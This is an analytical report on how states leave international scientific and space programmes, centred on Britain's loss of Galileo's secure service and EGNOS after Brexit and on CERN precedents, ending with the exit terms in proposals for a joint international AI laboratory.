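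Autonomy also involves enforcement. According to the preamble, a breach of the PRS security rules can harm users other than the one who caused it, so every participant has an interest in how the others behave. The Commission can audit a member's national authority, issue a recommendation that the authority must answer within three months, and take the matter to the European Parliament and the Council. Its powers over a third country are limited to those in its agreement with that country. Britain had offered to accept the same rules as members, and a treaty could have included audits. But the EU would still have had no say over British law, and no EU court would have had authority over British courts to settle a dispute unless Britain agreed.

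Britain and the EU had very similar worries. RUSI says sovereign navigation systems are appealing because the United States could shut down access to GPS in a conflict. The EU did not want to depend on the Americans or the British for its secure signal, and Britain did not want to depend on the EU for a signal it could not inspect. Each position was reasonable by itself, but the two were incompatible because Britain could have regained its independence only by reducing the EU's.

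In May 2018 Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, also reminded Britain that it had helped to write the rules. The European Parliament's *Global navigation satellite system (GNSS)* (2011) records that Parliament and the Council adopted the PRS rules in October 2011, when Britain had elected members in Parliament and ministers in the Council. Britain could hardly claim that the EU had invented the restrictions to punish it for leaving. But the legislators were probably thinking of countries that had always been outside the Union, and nothing in the text suggests that they considered what should happen to a member that helped to build the system and then left. Parliament and the Council could also have changed the rule.

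### Why Britain got no refund

Newspapers reported that Britain might claim about £1 billion for its investment in Galileo, according to AFP's *UK to demand EU repayment in Brexit satellite row* (2018). In its note, Britain named no sum and asked only that the two sides discuss its past contributions to space assets if the EU restricted its access. A senior EU official replied that there was "no basis" for reimbursing the 1.2 billion already invested, according to GeoConnexion's *UK sets out its position on Galileo*. The two figures are probably the same sum in different currencies, since £1 billion was worth about €1.14 billion at the time.

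Britain relied on paragraph 66 of the Joint Report, under which Galileo and the EU's other space assets were "not part of the financial settlement". It said it had agreed to leave them out because it expected to keep full access. It argued that if the EU took that access away, the financial question should be reopened.

This argument has some force as a matter of fairness. A government that expects to keep using a system has no reason to ask for its share of the cost back, and it might have negotiated differently if it had known what was coming. But the sentence Britain quoted does not make continued use a condition. It only leaves the assets out of the settlement. Read by itself, it helps the EU, because neither side could include the value of the satellites in the final bill.

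The wider rules did not support Britain's claim for a refund either. Its budget contributions had bought it no share in the satellites, and as a member it had already received benefits in return, including industrial contracts and a vote on how the programme developed. To get a refund, Britain would have had to persuade the other states to reopen a settlement that favoured them. It had little to offer them, because it had made clear that it wanted to stay in Galileo more than it wanted the money. The claim was probably more useful for pressing for access than as a serious attempt to recover £1 billion.

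### Britain stops asking

In June 2018 ESA's member states voted to go ahead with the next Galileo contracts, on terms that kept British firms out of the secure work. Britain had a vote at ESA but could not use it to change the terms, because ESA was buying the equipment for the EU, which set the security conditions. Britain's seat at ESA therefore gave it very little protection in Galileo, although it did protect Britain in ESA's own programmes.

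On 30 November 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that Britain would no longer seek access to the PRS for defence purposes and would explore building a system of its own. She did not want the armed forces to depend on a system that Britain could not be sure of. The decision followed from Britain's note of May 2018, in which it had ruled out paying for Galileo without a role in its security.

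Britain's exclusion was partly its own choice. EU law barred Britain from making security modules, but the EU had left it free to apply to use the signal as a third country. Britain might eventually have obtained that access, though the price and terms were never settled. It decided that the signal was not worth having for military purposes if it had no means of checking it.

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, later than planned, and when the transition period ended on 31 December it was no longer entitled to a member's access under the PRS Decision. The effect on its forces' daily operations was limited because the EU had not yet declared the PRS operational. The bigger loss was Britain's role in designing a service that its forces had expected to rely on for decades.

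### Norway, the United States and access in 2026

Norway and the United States had asked for access to the PRS before Britain voted to leave the EU. SatNews (2016) reported both requests in May and added that some of Galileo's owners were uncomfortable that national armed forces might become the largest users of a civilian system. On 6 June the Council authorised the Commission to open negotiations with both countries, according to Agence Europe's *Council gives green light for Galileo negotiations with Norway and US* (2016).

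Norway had the better starting position because it takes part in Galileo and contributes money to it through the European Economic Area, which links it to the EU's single market. It also hosts two ground stations under an earlier agreement, described in SatNews' *European Union + Norway… Ground Gains For Galileo* (2010). None of this gave it the PRS, so it had to negotiate access separately. Its experience supports the EU's claim that paying for Galileo and hosting equipment do not entitle a third country to the secure signal. The United States has its own military signal on GPS, so the PRS would be an addition or a back-up for it.

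Norway and the United States already had security of information agreements with the EU, since 2004 and 2007 respectively, so each needed only the agreement on access. Ten years after the Council's decision, neither appears to have a published access agreement. The delay may not show that the EU is unwilling, since there was no operational service to join, but it suggests that Britain would have waited years if it had applied in 2018.

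The EU has been quicker to share another secure service. Norway asked in April 2023 to join the EU's programmes for secure government satellite communications, and the Council authorised negotiations in December 2024, according to the preamble to an EU decision. EEAS's *EU boosts space cooperation with Norway and Iceland with Secure Connectivity Agreement* reports that the EU has since signed an agreement that also covers Iceland. The first part of the service had been operating since January 2026, so the EU already had something to share. The agreement does not cover the PRS, but it shows that the EU is willing to share a sensitive service with countries that have no vote in the EU.

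Ukraine may also get access to the PRS. According to an April 2025 headline in Space Intel Report's *Galileo PRS*, an EU defence White Paper favours this. Giving Ukraine access would go further than the EU's 2018 policy in one sense, since Ukraine is a third country at war. But the proposal is for use of the signal, which the Decision has always allowed, and not for a seat on the bodies that design and approve the system.

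The PRS was still not formally in service in mid-2026. Wall reported in *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* that the EU had missed its target of declaring the service operational by the end of 2025. He wrote that the satellites and ground equipment were ready but some paperwork remained. In June 2026 the EU's space agency, EUSPA (2026), reorganised itself to run the service around the clock and described the service's initial operational capability as "approaching". EU Space's website already lists partner countries' governments among the intended users.

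Britain does not seem to have made a new public request for access by October 2026. If it did, it would start in about the same position as Norway and the United States, because its security of information agreement with the EU has been in force since 2021. It would need an access agreement, and under the present rules it still could not make security modules. The Commission must review the access rules within two years of declaring the PRS operational and may then propose changes. If the declaration comes in late 2026, the review is due by late 2028.

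## What Britain lost, replaced and regained after 2020

Britain concluded the Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU on 24 December 2020, a week before the transition period ended. It confirmed that Britain would lose the PRS and ended British participation in the rest of Galileo and in EGNOS, the system that corrects satellite positions for aircraft. Britain had already dropped a plan for its own navigation satellites that September. Over the next six years it paid to rejoin two other EU programmes and kept postponing a decision on EGNOS.

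### What changed on 1 January 2021

| Programme or service | Britain's position from 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Galileo and EGNOS open signals | Free to use, as before |
| Galileo PRS | No access |
| Development of Galileo and EGNOS | Closed to Britain |
| EGNOS for aircraft landings | Available until 25 June 2021 |
| EU tracking of satellites and debris | Could use the services but not help develop them |
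| Copernicus (Earth observation) | Agreed in principle, not yet in force |
| ESA | Still a member |

Most people noticed no change because their phones went on using Galileo, but the firms that had built parts of it were worse off. Mikalef's *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* explained that British businesses and universities could no longer bid for EU satellite navigation contracts and might have trouble completing those they already held. European subsidiaries of British companies could apparently still work on EGNOS, according to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*. A company could therefore keep some of its business by doing the work on the continent, but that did little for engineers in Britain.

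### How aircraft lost EGNOS

EGNOS, the European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service, makes GPS accurate enough to guide an aircraft down towards a runway in cloud. Ground stations at precisely known locations measure the errors in GPS signals. A central computing system works out corrections, and three satellites broadcast them across Europe. The satellites also broadcast an integrity message, which indicates how large the remaining error could be. Pilots need this as much as the correction, because without it they could follow a dangerously wrong position without knowing.

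Large airports guide aircraft with radio beams from expensive equipment beside the runway. EGNOS gives small airports something similar without most of that equipment. With EGNOS, a pilot can descend to 200 feet before deciding whether to land, according to *GPS Approaches* (2021), a guide from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA. Without it, the limit is typically 400 feet or higher, and the difference depends on the terrain. For small aircraft approaching one runway at Sumburgh in Shetland, a chart in the guide gives the minimum height for clearing obstacles as 300 feet with EGNOS and 610 feet with sideways guidance only. If the cloud base is at 450 feet, a pilot with EGNOS will probably see the runway in time to land, but a pilot without it won't.

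British aircraft could still receive the EGNOS signal after 25 June 2021, and pilots could use it in phases of flight other than landing. But the EU no longer recognised the EGNOS Working Agreements, which set the terms on which airports could rely on the service for landings. Lord Davies of Gower, a pilot, told the House of Lords that Britain had lost the legal indemnity that came with the service, and that an accident while relying on it would undoubtedly invalidate the aircraft's insurance (Hansard's *European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service* (2025)). Because airports couldn't use EGNOS for landings without these agreements, the EU could stop that use without withholding keys, as it can with the PRS.

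The EGNOS signal still depends partly on Britain. Two of the ground stations that monitor it are at Swanwick and Glasgow, and both stayed in use after British airports lost the landing service. Aircraft can still use EGNOS to land in Jersey, Guernsey and Alderney, though not in the Isles of Scilly, because the Channel Islands had never been in the EU and had a separate agreement with the company that operates the service.

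Lord Lansley told the Lords that Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, had helped to fund the original EGNOS scheme through ESA. The EU later took over the operation and funding of EGNOS, so Britain's ESA membership no longer gave it access.

### Why Britain did not pay to keep it

Britain asked to use the service without joining the programme. The EU insisted on full participation at full cost, which the government decided was not value for money, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. Peers later put the price at £30 million to £35 million a year, but in June 2025 the transport minister would not confirm that this was still the cost.

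Air Traffic Management, a trade publication, reports that 19 British airports had EGNOS procedures before the exit and that as many as 72 have lost access. At £30 million a year, the service would have cost about £1.6 million for each of the 19 airports, or about £420,000 for each of the 72. The government's decision looks reasonable at the higher figure and much less so at the lower one, so the judgement depends largely on how many airports would have adopted the system. The farming benefits that supporters also count add little to the case for paying because, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government expected farmers to keep using the free EGNOS signal.

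Nobody has published a reliable count of the flights lost. When an MP asked how many commercial flights had not been completed because of the withdrawal, the government gave no figure (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*). The satellite company Viasat found that close to 40% of the flights one regional operator cancelled because of weather could have gone ahead with a British equivalent of EGNOS, but Viasat ran the trial of that equivalent and so has an interest in a high figure. In March 2026 Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, said that EGNOS could have prevented about 40% of diversions at Stornoway, Benbecula and Barra. Alistair Carmichael, the MP for Orkney and Shetland, said that cancellations to island communities had trebled since Britain lost access (Hansard's *European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service* (2026)). The loss of EGNOS can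 hardly explain all of that increase, especially if the comparison starts in 2021, when the pandemic had grounded many flights.

Ministers say that flying is as safe as before and that air ambulances have other procedures for poor visibility. Several peers disagree about the ambulances, and Lord Berkeley told the Lords of many cases in which they had been unable to fly. Ordinary passenger flights can be as safe as before and still be disrupted, because a pilot who can't see the runway at 400 feet climbs away and lands on another island.

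Britain has also tested a substitute for EGNOS, the EU's satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS). ESA's *UK SBAS Test-Bed Phase 2* describes a test system that generated corrections in Nottingham and sent them from Goonhilly in Cornwall to a satellite. The system produced a stable, continuous signal. Britain ran this work through an ESA programme, so its ESA membership at least helped it to test a replacement.

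Lord Berkeley estimated that turning the test into a working service would cost £1 billion over ten years, with running costs higher than those of EGNOS. Ten years of EGNOS at the price Britain refused would cost £300 million to £350 million. Berkeley is campaigning to rejoin, and his figure is rough, but a British system would have to cost about two-thirds less than he estimates to match the European price.

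### The British satellite navigation system

In August 2018, while still asking for access to the PRS, Britain announced a £92 million, 18-month study of a navigation system of its own. The system was meant to meet British security requirements and support the country's space and cryptography industries. *UK government reboots independent GPS plans* (Tyson, 2020) cites a Daily Telegraph report that the full system would have cost about £5 billion. The commentary site Reaction cited an estimate of £4 billion to £5 billion.

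The UK government ended the programme on 30 September 2020, before building any satellites. It said the work had developed British expertise in spacecraft and antenna design. The study had cost £64 million by then, according to *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020), a blog post that cites official figures.

Replacing Galileo would have cost Britain four or five times the roughly £1 billion it had invested in the programme. The comparison is rough, since the £1 billion is a share of past spending and the replacement cost is an early estimate for a whole system. Navigation satellites circle the Earth, and a receiver needs several of them in view at once, so a system for one country needs nearly as many satellites as a system for twenty-seven, and a country that leaves can't save money by building only its share. EGNOS covers a region and costs far less than Galileo, but a national version still seems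 to cost about three times as much as taking part.

For the higher price, Britain would have owned every satellite and could have checked every component, which was the control it had wanted from the EU. Ministers decided in 2020 that this was not worth £5 billion. Britain's armed forces still have the military codes for GPS, as Lord Lansley pointed out, so they rely on a secure signal that another government controls. Britain refused a similar arrangement with the EU in 2018. It has depended on the Americans for much longer, but the inconsistency weakens its claim that anything less than full involvement in Galileo was useless.

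In 2020 the government also agreed to pay £400 million for a 45% stake in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. Reaction mentions early claims that OneWeb would provide navigation, and describes the reasons for the purchase as unclear. OneWeb had designed its satellites for communications, so the stake did not give Britain a ready-made replacement for Galileo.

The UK Space Agency's *Space Based PNT Programme* describes the official successor, which began in October 2020 and looked for newer ways to provide positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) from space. By November 2021 the programme had developed ten concepts, summarised in the UK Space Agency's *Space-based PNT Technical Concepts*. Since then the government has focused more on coping with a loss of satellite signals. It published a policy framework in 2023, created a National PNT Office and is developing proposals for a national timing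 centre and a long-range radio navigation system. In 2025 it committed £57 million to ESA's navigation programmes, which support British companies working on new products (UK Space Agency). This preserves some of the industry's skills at roughly a hundredth of the cost of a British Galileo.

### Paying to rejoin Horizon and Copernicus

Britain did return to two larger programmes: Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund for 2021 to 2027, and Copernicus, its Earth observation programme. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement contains general terms for British participation in EU programmes but left a joint committee to adopt the protocol admitting Britain to particular ones. A declaration attached to the agreement said the committee should do this at the earliest opportunity but gave no date.

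In early 2021 Mikalef expected Britain to confirm its place in Copernicus within months, but it took three years. The EU withheld its approval while the two sides argued about trade rules for Northern Ireland, a dispute unrelated to research or satellites. Britain complained that the delay broke the agreement and in August 2022 asked for formal consultations. The two sides largely settled the Northern Ireland dispute in February 2023 and reached a deal on the programmes that September. On 1 January 2024 Britain became an associated country, meaning that it takes part in the programmes and pays for them without being an EU member.

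Britain did not have to pay for the three years it had missed. It had meanwhile spent its own money guaranteeing grants for researchers who won Horizon competitions but could not receive EU funds. British companies also could not compete for the EU's Copernicus contracts during the delay, though Britain still took part in ESA's share of the programme.

The European Commission estimated that Britain would pay almost €2.6 billion a year on average, about €2.4 billion of it for Horizon. Under the agreement, Britain's main contribution depends on the size of its economy relative to the EU's. Britain also pays a participation fee, which rises in stages to 4% of that contribution. British representatives may attend the committees that oversee the programmes, but only as observers without a vote.

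A contribution based on national income can be a bad bargain for a country whose scientists win few grants, as Spain found at CERN in the 1960s. The agreement therefore compares what Britain pays into Horizon with what its researchers win. At first, Britain automatically had to pay more if those winnings exceeded the corresponding contribution by more than 8% in two consecutive years, but it could only ask for a review if they fell short. The 2023 deal added a temporary automatic correction in Britain's favour for a shortfall of more than 16%. Britain had a good argument for this, because many of its researchers had stopped applying or had lost their European partners during the delay.

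The EU can suspend British participation if Britain does not pay, or if it significantly changes the conditions under which it joined, for example by making it harder for foreign researchers to enter the country. Suspension blocks new grants but leaves existing ones in force. If the problem lasts for a year, the EU can end British participation in the programme. Britain can leave a programme early if changes to it raise the cost by more than 15%, or if the EU shuts British participants out of more than 10% of it. Either side can also terminate the whole Trade and Cooperation Agreement on twelve months' notice, which would end the basis for participation.

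These rules give a scientist who already has a grant much more protection than the 2020 agreement gave Britain's entry. The EU could suspend a participant only for a reason listed in the treaty, but it could delay Britain's entry just by not acting in the joint committee.

### Talks up to late 2026

The British government has become more open to rejoining EGNOS but has not decided whether to do so. In 2021 it had no plans to reopen negotiations. In June 2025 the transport minister told the Lords that better relations with the EU would allow Britain to take part if it chose to. Lord Lansley asked whether the same was true of Galileo, and the minister said he was not equipped to answer. That October the science minister was still considering options for a system like EGNOS (Vallance (2025), in *Letter from Minister Vallance to Lord Berkeley*). In March 2026 the aviation minister, Keir Mather,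 promised MPs a review that would cover the costs and benefits of rejoining.

Other countries outside the EU already use EGNOS under agreements with the Commission (Armengou-Miret and Hamwi, 2026, *EGNOS*), so Britain would not be asking for an exception. British use of EGNOS would also avoid the problem that blocked a deal on the PRS, because EGNOS has no secret design for Britain to inspect. The obstacle in 2020 was the price, and the EU has not become more willing to offer discounts. When the Council approved talks on British access to the EU electricity market in March 2026, it said it consistently linked market access to "a fair financial contribution" (The London Economic, *'Breturn' edges step closer as EU Council greenlights key talks with UK*).

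Britain and the EU have moved faster on security. They formed a security and defence partnership in 2025, and at their summit on 20 November 2026 they announced that they had finished negotiating an agreement on British participation in the EU's civilian crisis missions (The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* (2026)). António Costa, the president of the European Council, said they had also expanded cooperation on space security, according to Report's *Costa* (2026). He gave no details, and such cooperation need not include access to Galileo.

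Secure satellite communications may offer Britain another route into EU space programmes. IRIS² is a planned EU constellation for military and diplomatic traffic, with its first launches due by 2029. Mediasat's *EU opens talks with Ukraine on joining Govsatcom and IRIS²* (2026) reports that Britain and Norway were both mentioned in 2025 as possible non-EU partners. Norway has since signed its agreement on secure connectivity, and in September 2026 Ukraine began negotiating to join both IRIS² and the existing service, Govsatcom. If Britain wants to help design IRIS², as it did with Galileo, it has more reason to apply before the satellites are built.

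## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the exits covered so far. The ESA row gives the convention's rules, because no state seems to have left the agency. EGNOS has its own row because Britain lost access to it over the price, whereas it lost access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) over security.

| Case | Who decided | Notice | Money still owed | Physical assets | Acquired rights | Continuing service | Duties of secrecy | Way back |
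| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain at CERN, 1968 | Spain | Under five months, then a delay | None on record | CERN kept them | No clause | Published results, shared film | Few, as CERN publishes | Rejoined in 1983 with a second entry payment |
| Russia at CERN, 2024 | CERN's members | About 11 months, after 18 months' warning | None reported | Detector parts stayed | A year as authors | Published results | Partners' proprietary information only for the experiment | New agreement |
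| A member leaving ESA | The member, or two-thirds of all members | To the end of the next year if it resigns | Its share of existing contracts | ESA keeps them | Kept, but undefined | None promised | Technology transfers may need approval | Consent of all members |
| Britain and the PRS, 2020 | Britain left the EU, and EU law ended its access | None specific to the PRS | None for Galileo, and no refund | The EU kept them | None recognised | Open signal only | Must protect EU classified information | Access agreement, without security modules |
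| Britain and EGNOS, 2021 | Britain refused the price | Almost six months after the transition | None reported | Stations in Britain stayed in use | None recognised | Free signal, but not for landings | None known | Paid participation, under review |

In every case the programme kept the equipment, and no departing state is known to have got its money back. What a state had paid for or built therefore explains little of the difference in outcomes. Most of the difference comes from whether the benefit was openly available or depended on keys and approvals, whether the treaty provided for the exit, and whether the split was over money or trust.

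### Published results, keys and approvals

Exit rules matter less when members can exclude non-members from the benefits. The law professor Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, gives free trade agreements as an example. A state that leaves one loses the lower tariffs, so the agreement can have a generous exit clause without many members using it. A state that leaves an environmental treaty still benefits from the other members' efforts, so its drafters have more reason to make leaving difficult.

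The PRS resembles the trade agreement. The EU needed no penalty to discourage members from leaving, because a country without keys can't use the secure signal. CERN's papers are closer to the environmental treaty, because Spanish theorists could read them during the fourteen years when their government paid nothing. But CERN can withhold machine time, contracts and a vote from a country that leaves, which gives countries with experimental physicists a reason to stay that countries with only theorists lack.

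An organisation that gives a product away can still control uses that need certification or legal cover, as the loss of EGNOS landings showed.

### Exits that the rules did and did not foresee

CERN could end its agreement with Russia without proving fault, because the agreement had a notice clause. There was also a clause in Spain's case, but it did not cover suspending a notice, so the Council improvised a solution that benefited Spain. The EU's rules on Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) did not provide for former members, so Britain was in the same legal position as a country that had contributed nothing.

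The drafters of the Vienna Convention disagreed about whether a state could leave a treaty that has no exit clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes two reports to the UN's International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that, with some exceptions, a party could not leave such a treaty unilaterally. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock instead proposed lists of the treaties that states could and could not leave. They could leave treaties on scientific and technical cooperation and treaties that set up international organisations, but not treaties on disarmament or the maintenance of peace. The final text of Article 56 has no lists and refers only to the parties' intentions and the nature of the treaty.

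A joint AI laboratory could fit both of Waldock's lists. It would be a scientific organisation, but its treaty might also limit what members could build on their own, much as an arms control treaty does. If the founders left out an exit clause, a departing state and the remaining members could each make a respectable legal case about whether that state had the right to leave.

### Money and trust

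Disputes over money left more room for compromise. Spain came back to CERN with a six-year discount. Britain joined Horizon with a correction in case its researchers won too little funding, and it can probably still pay to rejoin EGNOS. But Russia could not have kept its place at CERN by paying more, and the EU would not show Britain the Galileo designs even though Britain offered to pay its share.

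The distinction has exceptions. If Roqué is right that CERN agreed to halve Spain's fee, Spain left after winning the argument about money. The long wait for Horizon came from the dispute over Northern Ireland, not from the cost or from distrust of British scientists.

Different factors determined how much a leaver lost and how easily it could return. Spain left CERN over money and CERN's members ended Russia's participation over a war, but both countries kept access to CERN's published results. Britain lost full use of both EGNOS and the PRS, but EGNOS was the only one it could pay to rejoin on the terms it wanted.

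### What easy exit gives to a member

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Helfer applies this to treaties and points out that the threat of exit can strengthen a state's voice. A state that gives notice can bargain until the notice expires. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after they had changed.

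Leaving is also lawful, unlike breaking a treaty, so the remaining members can't use the treaty's penalties against a state that follows the exit procedure. They can mainly respond by withholding benefits, which is another reason it matters whether the benefit depends on keys.

Threats to leave should work better for states that the others can't easily replace. Britain was ELDO's largest payer and built the first stage of its rocket, and its partners agreed to let it pay a much smaller share. Spain mattered far less to CERN. It got discounts but had no obvious way to force the others to give it the new accelerator.

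Easy exit may also encourage more states to join and to agree to more ambitious commitments. Governments can't know whether a programme will be worth its cost in twenty years, and Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance against a bad outcome.

Most treaties provide some insurance of this kind. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of the agreements in her sample let a party withdraw, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state set aside some obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of the same book, reports that the typical agreement has a fixed duration, as CERN's agreement with Russia did.

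CERN's power to reduce a member's fee, which it used again for Spain in the 1990s, works somewhat like an escape clause. A government that can get temporary relief has less need to threaten to leave, although the other members must trust it to pay the money back.

### What costly exit gives to those who stay

Once a programme is running, an easy exit can hurt the members that want to continue. Helfer warns that governments may leave, or threaten to, whenever their obligations become inconvenient, and that others may invest too little in the first place because they fear their partners won't stay. Accelerators and satellite systems are especially vulnerable to this problem because a half-built one is worth very little.

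ESA's 20% threshold for leaving a programme is a compromise, because it protects a state against a serious mistake but not a small disappointment. Participants decide for each programme whether to add the full-share rule, so they can accept stricter terms for a large satellite than for a preliminary study.

Koremenos argues that notice periods and similar conditions prevent states from using flexible clauses opportunistically. Strict terms can also deter governments that aren't serious about a project from joining. But if the terms are too strict, states may refuse to sign, or may sign and then break the treaty when its costs rise. Helfer doubts that negotiators can find exactly the right balance.

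Banning exit doesn't reliably keep states in. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, even though its constitution had no exit clause. When they came back a few years later, they and the organization treated the break as a pause in participation. States returning in such cases often paid part of the dues they had missed. Spain instead made a new entry payment when it rejoined CERN, and Britain paid nothing for the years it had missed in Horizon.

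### How often states leave and come back

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that, "by some calculations", governments do not follow through on about 90% of their threats to leave. Its dataset covers 198 countries and 534 organisations and contains 488 exits since 1914. About four-fifths of the exits are withdrawals, and the rest are forced suspensions. The paper counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase.

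The dataset comes mainly from press reports, with some material from the organisations' archives, so it may miss some exits from small technical bodies that newspapers did not report. It covers only formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

The 90% figure suggests that governments often use threats to bargain, but it doesn't show how many threats succeed. A government may also drop a threat because it was bluffing or lost an election. In one clear success, the United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

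About half of the states that leave an organisation later return, and they tend to do so after a change in the organisation or in politics at home. The figure is hard to interpret because recent leavers have had little time to return and some states leave more than once. The Netherlands, for example, left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and 1970 and returned both times.

Leaving also harms a country's standing outside the organisation. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that after a country leaves, firms that assess political risk are more likely to downgrade it and other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it. One departure doesn't usually lead to others, but this is more likely when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five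 years.

Organisations usually survive withdrawals, although they are at greater risk when a founder leaves. CERN survived the departure of Yugoslavia, a founder. Britain did more damage to ELDO, without formally leaving, than Yugoslavia did to CERN, because ELDO's other members depended on the British rocket stage.

### Spain and Britain compared with other leavers

Spain followed the general pattern. It was dissatisfied with its fee, tried to negotiate and then threatened to leave. It was one of the minority of states that carried out the threat, and roughly half of those, including Spain, later came back. By the time it returned, Spain had become a democracy and CERN's budget was more predictable.

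Spain's case fits less well with another finding by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, that states losing power are more likely to withdraw because they expect to have less influence later, while rising states have reason to wait. Spain was a rising state in the 1960s, but its growth also raised its fee, so the finance ministry had little reason to wait for more influence.

Britain is harder to classify because its departure from the EU counts as one withdrawal without a return, yet it has paid to rejoin Horizon and Copernicus. It is reviewing EGNOS and has made no new public request for access to the PRS. A count of returning members would miss these partial returns, which matter more to a scientist or an airport than EU membership does.

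Britain carried out its threat not to pay for Galileo without a role in the system's security, but it dropped its plan to build a replacement. That plan probably gave Britain little leverage, because the EU could see how expensive a replacement would be.

Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year after a state announces its withdrawal. The longer periods at CERN and ESA give the remaining members more time to replace money and staff, and the departing government more time to change its mind.

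### Limits of the comparison

The cases are few, and each combines several possible causes. The PRS used keys, Britain and the EU distrusted each other's control over it, and the rules did not foresee a former member. With only one such case, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Comparing it with EGNOS helps a little, because there the same two parties disagreed about money rather than control, but EGNOS is a far less sensitive service.

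The cases are also mostly European. CERN, ESA and the EU have permanent staff, courts or arbitration, and members that cooperate on many other things. Spain's partners, for example, had reasons beyond physics to want it back in CERN. States with weaker ties might enforce exit terms more harshly or ignore them.

Most of the technology was civilian. The PRS is the only case here with armed forces among its main intended users, and it was not yet in service when Britain lost access.

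The wider statistics don't fill these gaps. Russia was never a member of CERN, and EGNOS and the PRS are services, so losing access in those cases would not count as withdrawing from an organisation. Leaving one ESA programme while keeping a seat at the agency would not count either. The dataset can show how often states return to an organisation, but not what they were allowed to keep while they were away.

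## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory and their exit terms

As of October 2026, no group of states appears to run a joint laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Researchers have drafted several plans for one, which cover joining, voting and security in some detail but hardly mention leaving. One of the most detailed plans copies Intelsat, a satellite consortium that had thorough exit rules, including a formula for paying a departing member its share.

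### The nearest arrangements

Europe has the closest arrangements to a joint AI laboratory, but they share computers and research money, not frontier models. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, includes Britain and other non-EU members. The EU's AI Factories programme supports start-ups and academic researchers, but Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) judge in *Building CERN for AI* that it lacks the scale for frontier work. The European Commission has also announced a Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the CERN for AI plan, thinks RAISE could become the planned laboratory's research hub if the Commission designs it well. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre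 that AI needs.

### What the plans offer a member that leaves

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. Its members would stop such training at home and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that had not signed or did not comply.

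The paper sets exit terms for scientists but not for countries. Scientists who left MAGIC could not work on similar projects and could go to prison for revealing secrets. A country that left would presumably count as a non-signatory and lose its supply of chips even if it still respected the training ban, so it would have little reason to respect the ban.

Petropoulos and colleagues pay more attention to misconduct. Full members of their laboratory would vote and work with its most sensitive models, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. The laboratory could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access or, for a serious breach such as passing on technology without permission, expel it. In that example, expulsion would come only after the technology had been passed on. The plan does not cover what an expelled or departing member keeps.

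A former member's access to the laboratory's models would depend on how they were released. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers. A former member could keep using the published models but would lose access to the hosted ones. The licensed models are more difficult, because a firm in the departing country might already have the weights, and its right to use them would depend on its licence.

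The plan would also place the laboratory under EU law, like EuroHPC, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among its founders. Britain belongs to EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes. If the laboratory admitted non-EU founders the same way, a founder might lose its place when its association ended, even if it had broken none of the laboratory's own rules.

Petropoulos and colleagues take CERN as their model for long-term funding and say its members commit for at least seven years. But CERN's bar on withdrawal ran out for everyone in 1961, so a laboratory that copied it would bind a late joiner for less than seven years, or not at all.

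*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty, offered as a rough sketch. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Members would need permission to train any model above a high threshold of computation. In return they would receive votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips.

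The draft has no article on withdrawal or expulsion, but its rules for non-members suggest how a former member might be treated. A non-member that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member would be in good standing, so it would receive some of the profits and could pay to use models the project had released. A former member could qualify with a two-thirds majority vote, but it would lose its right to buy advanced chips. It might be able to keep the equity it had paid for, since the draft lets companies hold equity without a vote. It could not take a working model with it without other founders' help, because each of the nine founders would hold only part of the encrypted weights and six would have to agree to unlock them.

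If states signed either the MAGIC plan or Forethought's draft without an exit clause, the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and a member might have no right to leave. If it did leave lawfully, its promise not to train large models would normally end with its membership. A state could therefore join, learn how the laboratory trained its models, and leave to build its own. Founders could prevent this by making the promise outlast membership, though some governments would refuse to sign a promise they could never withdraw.

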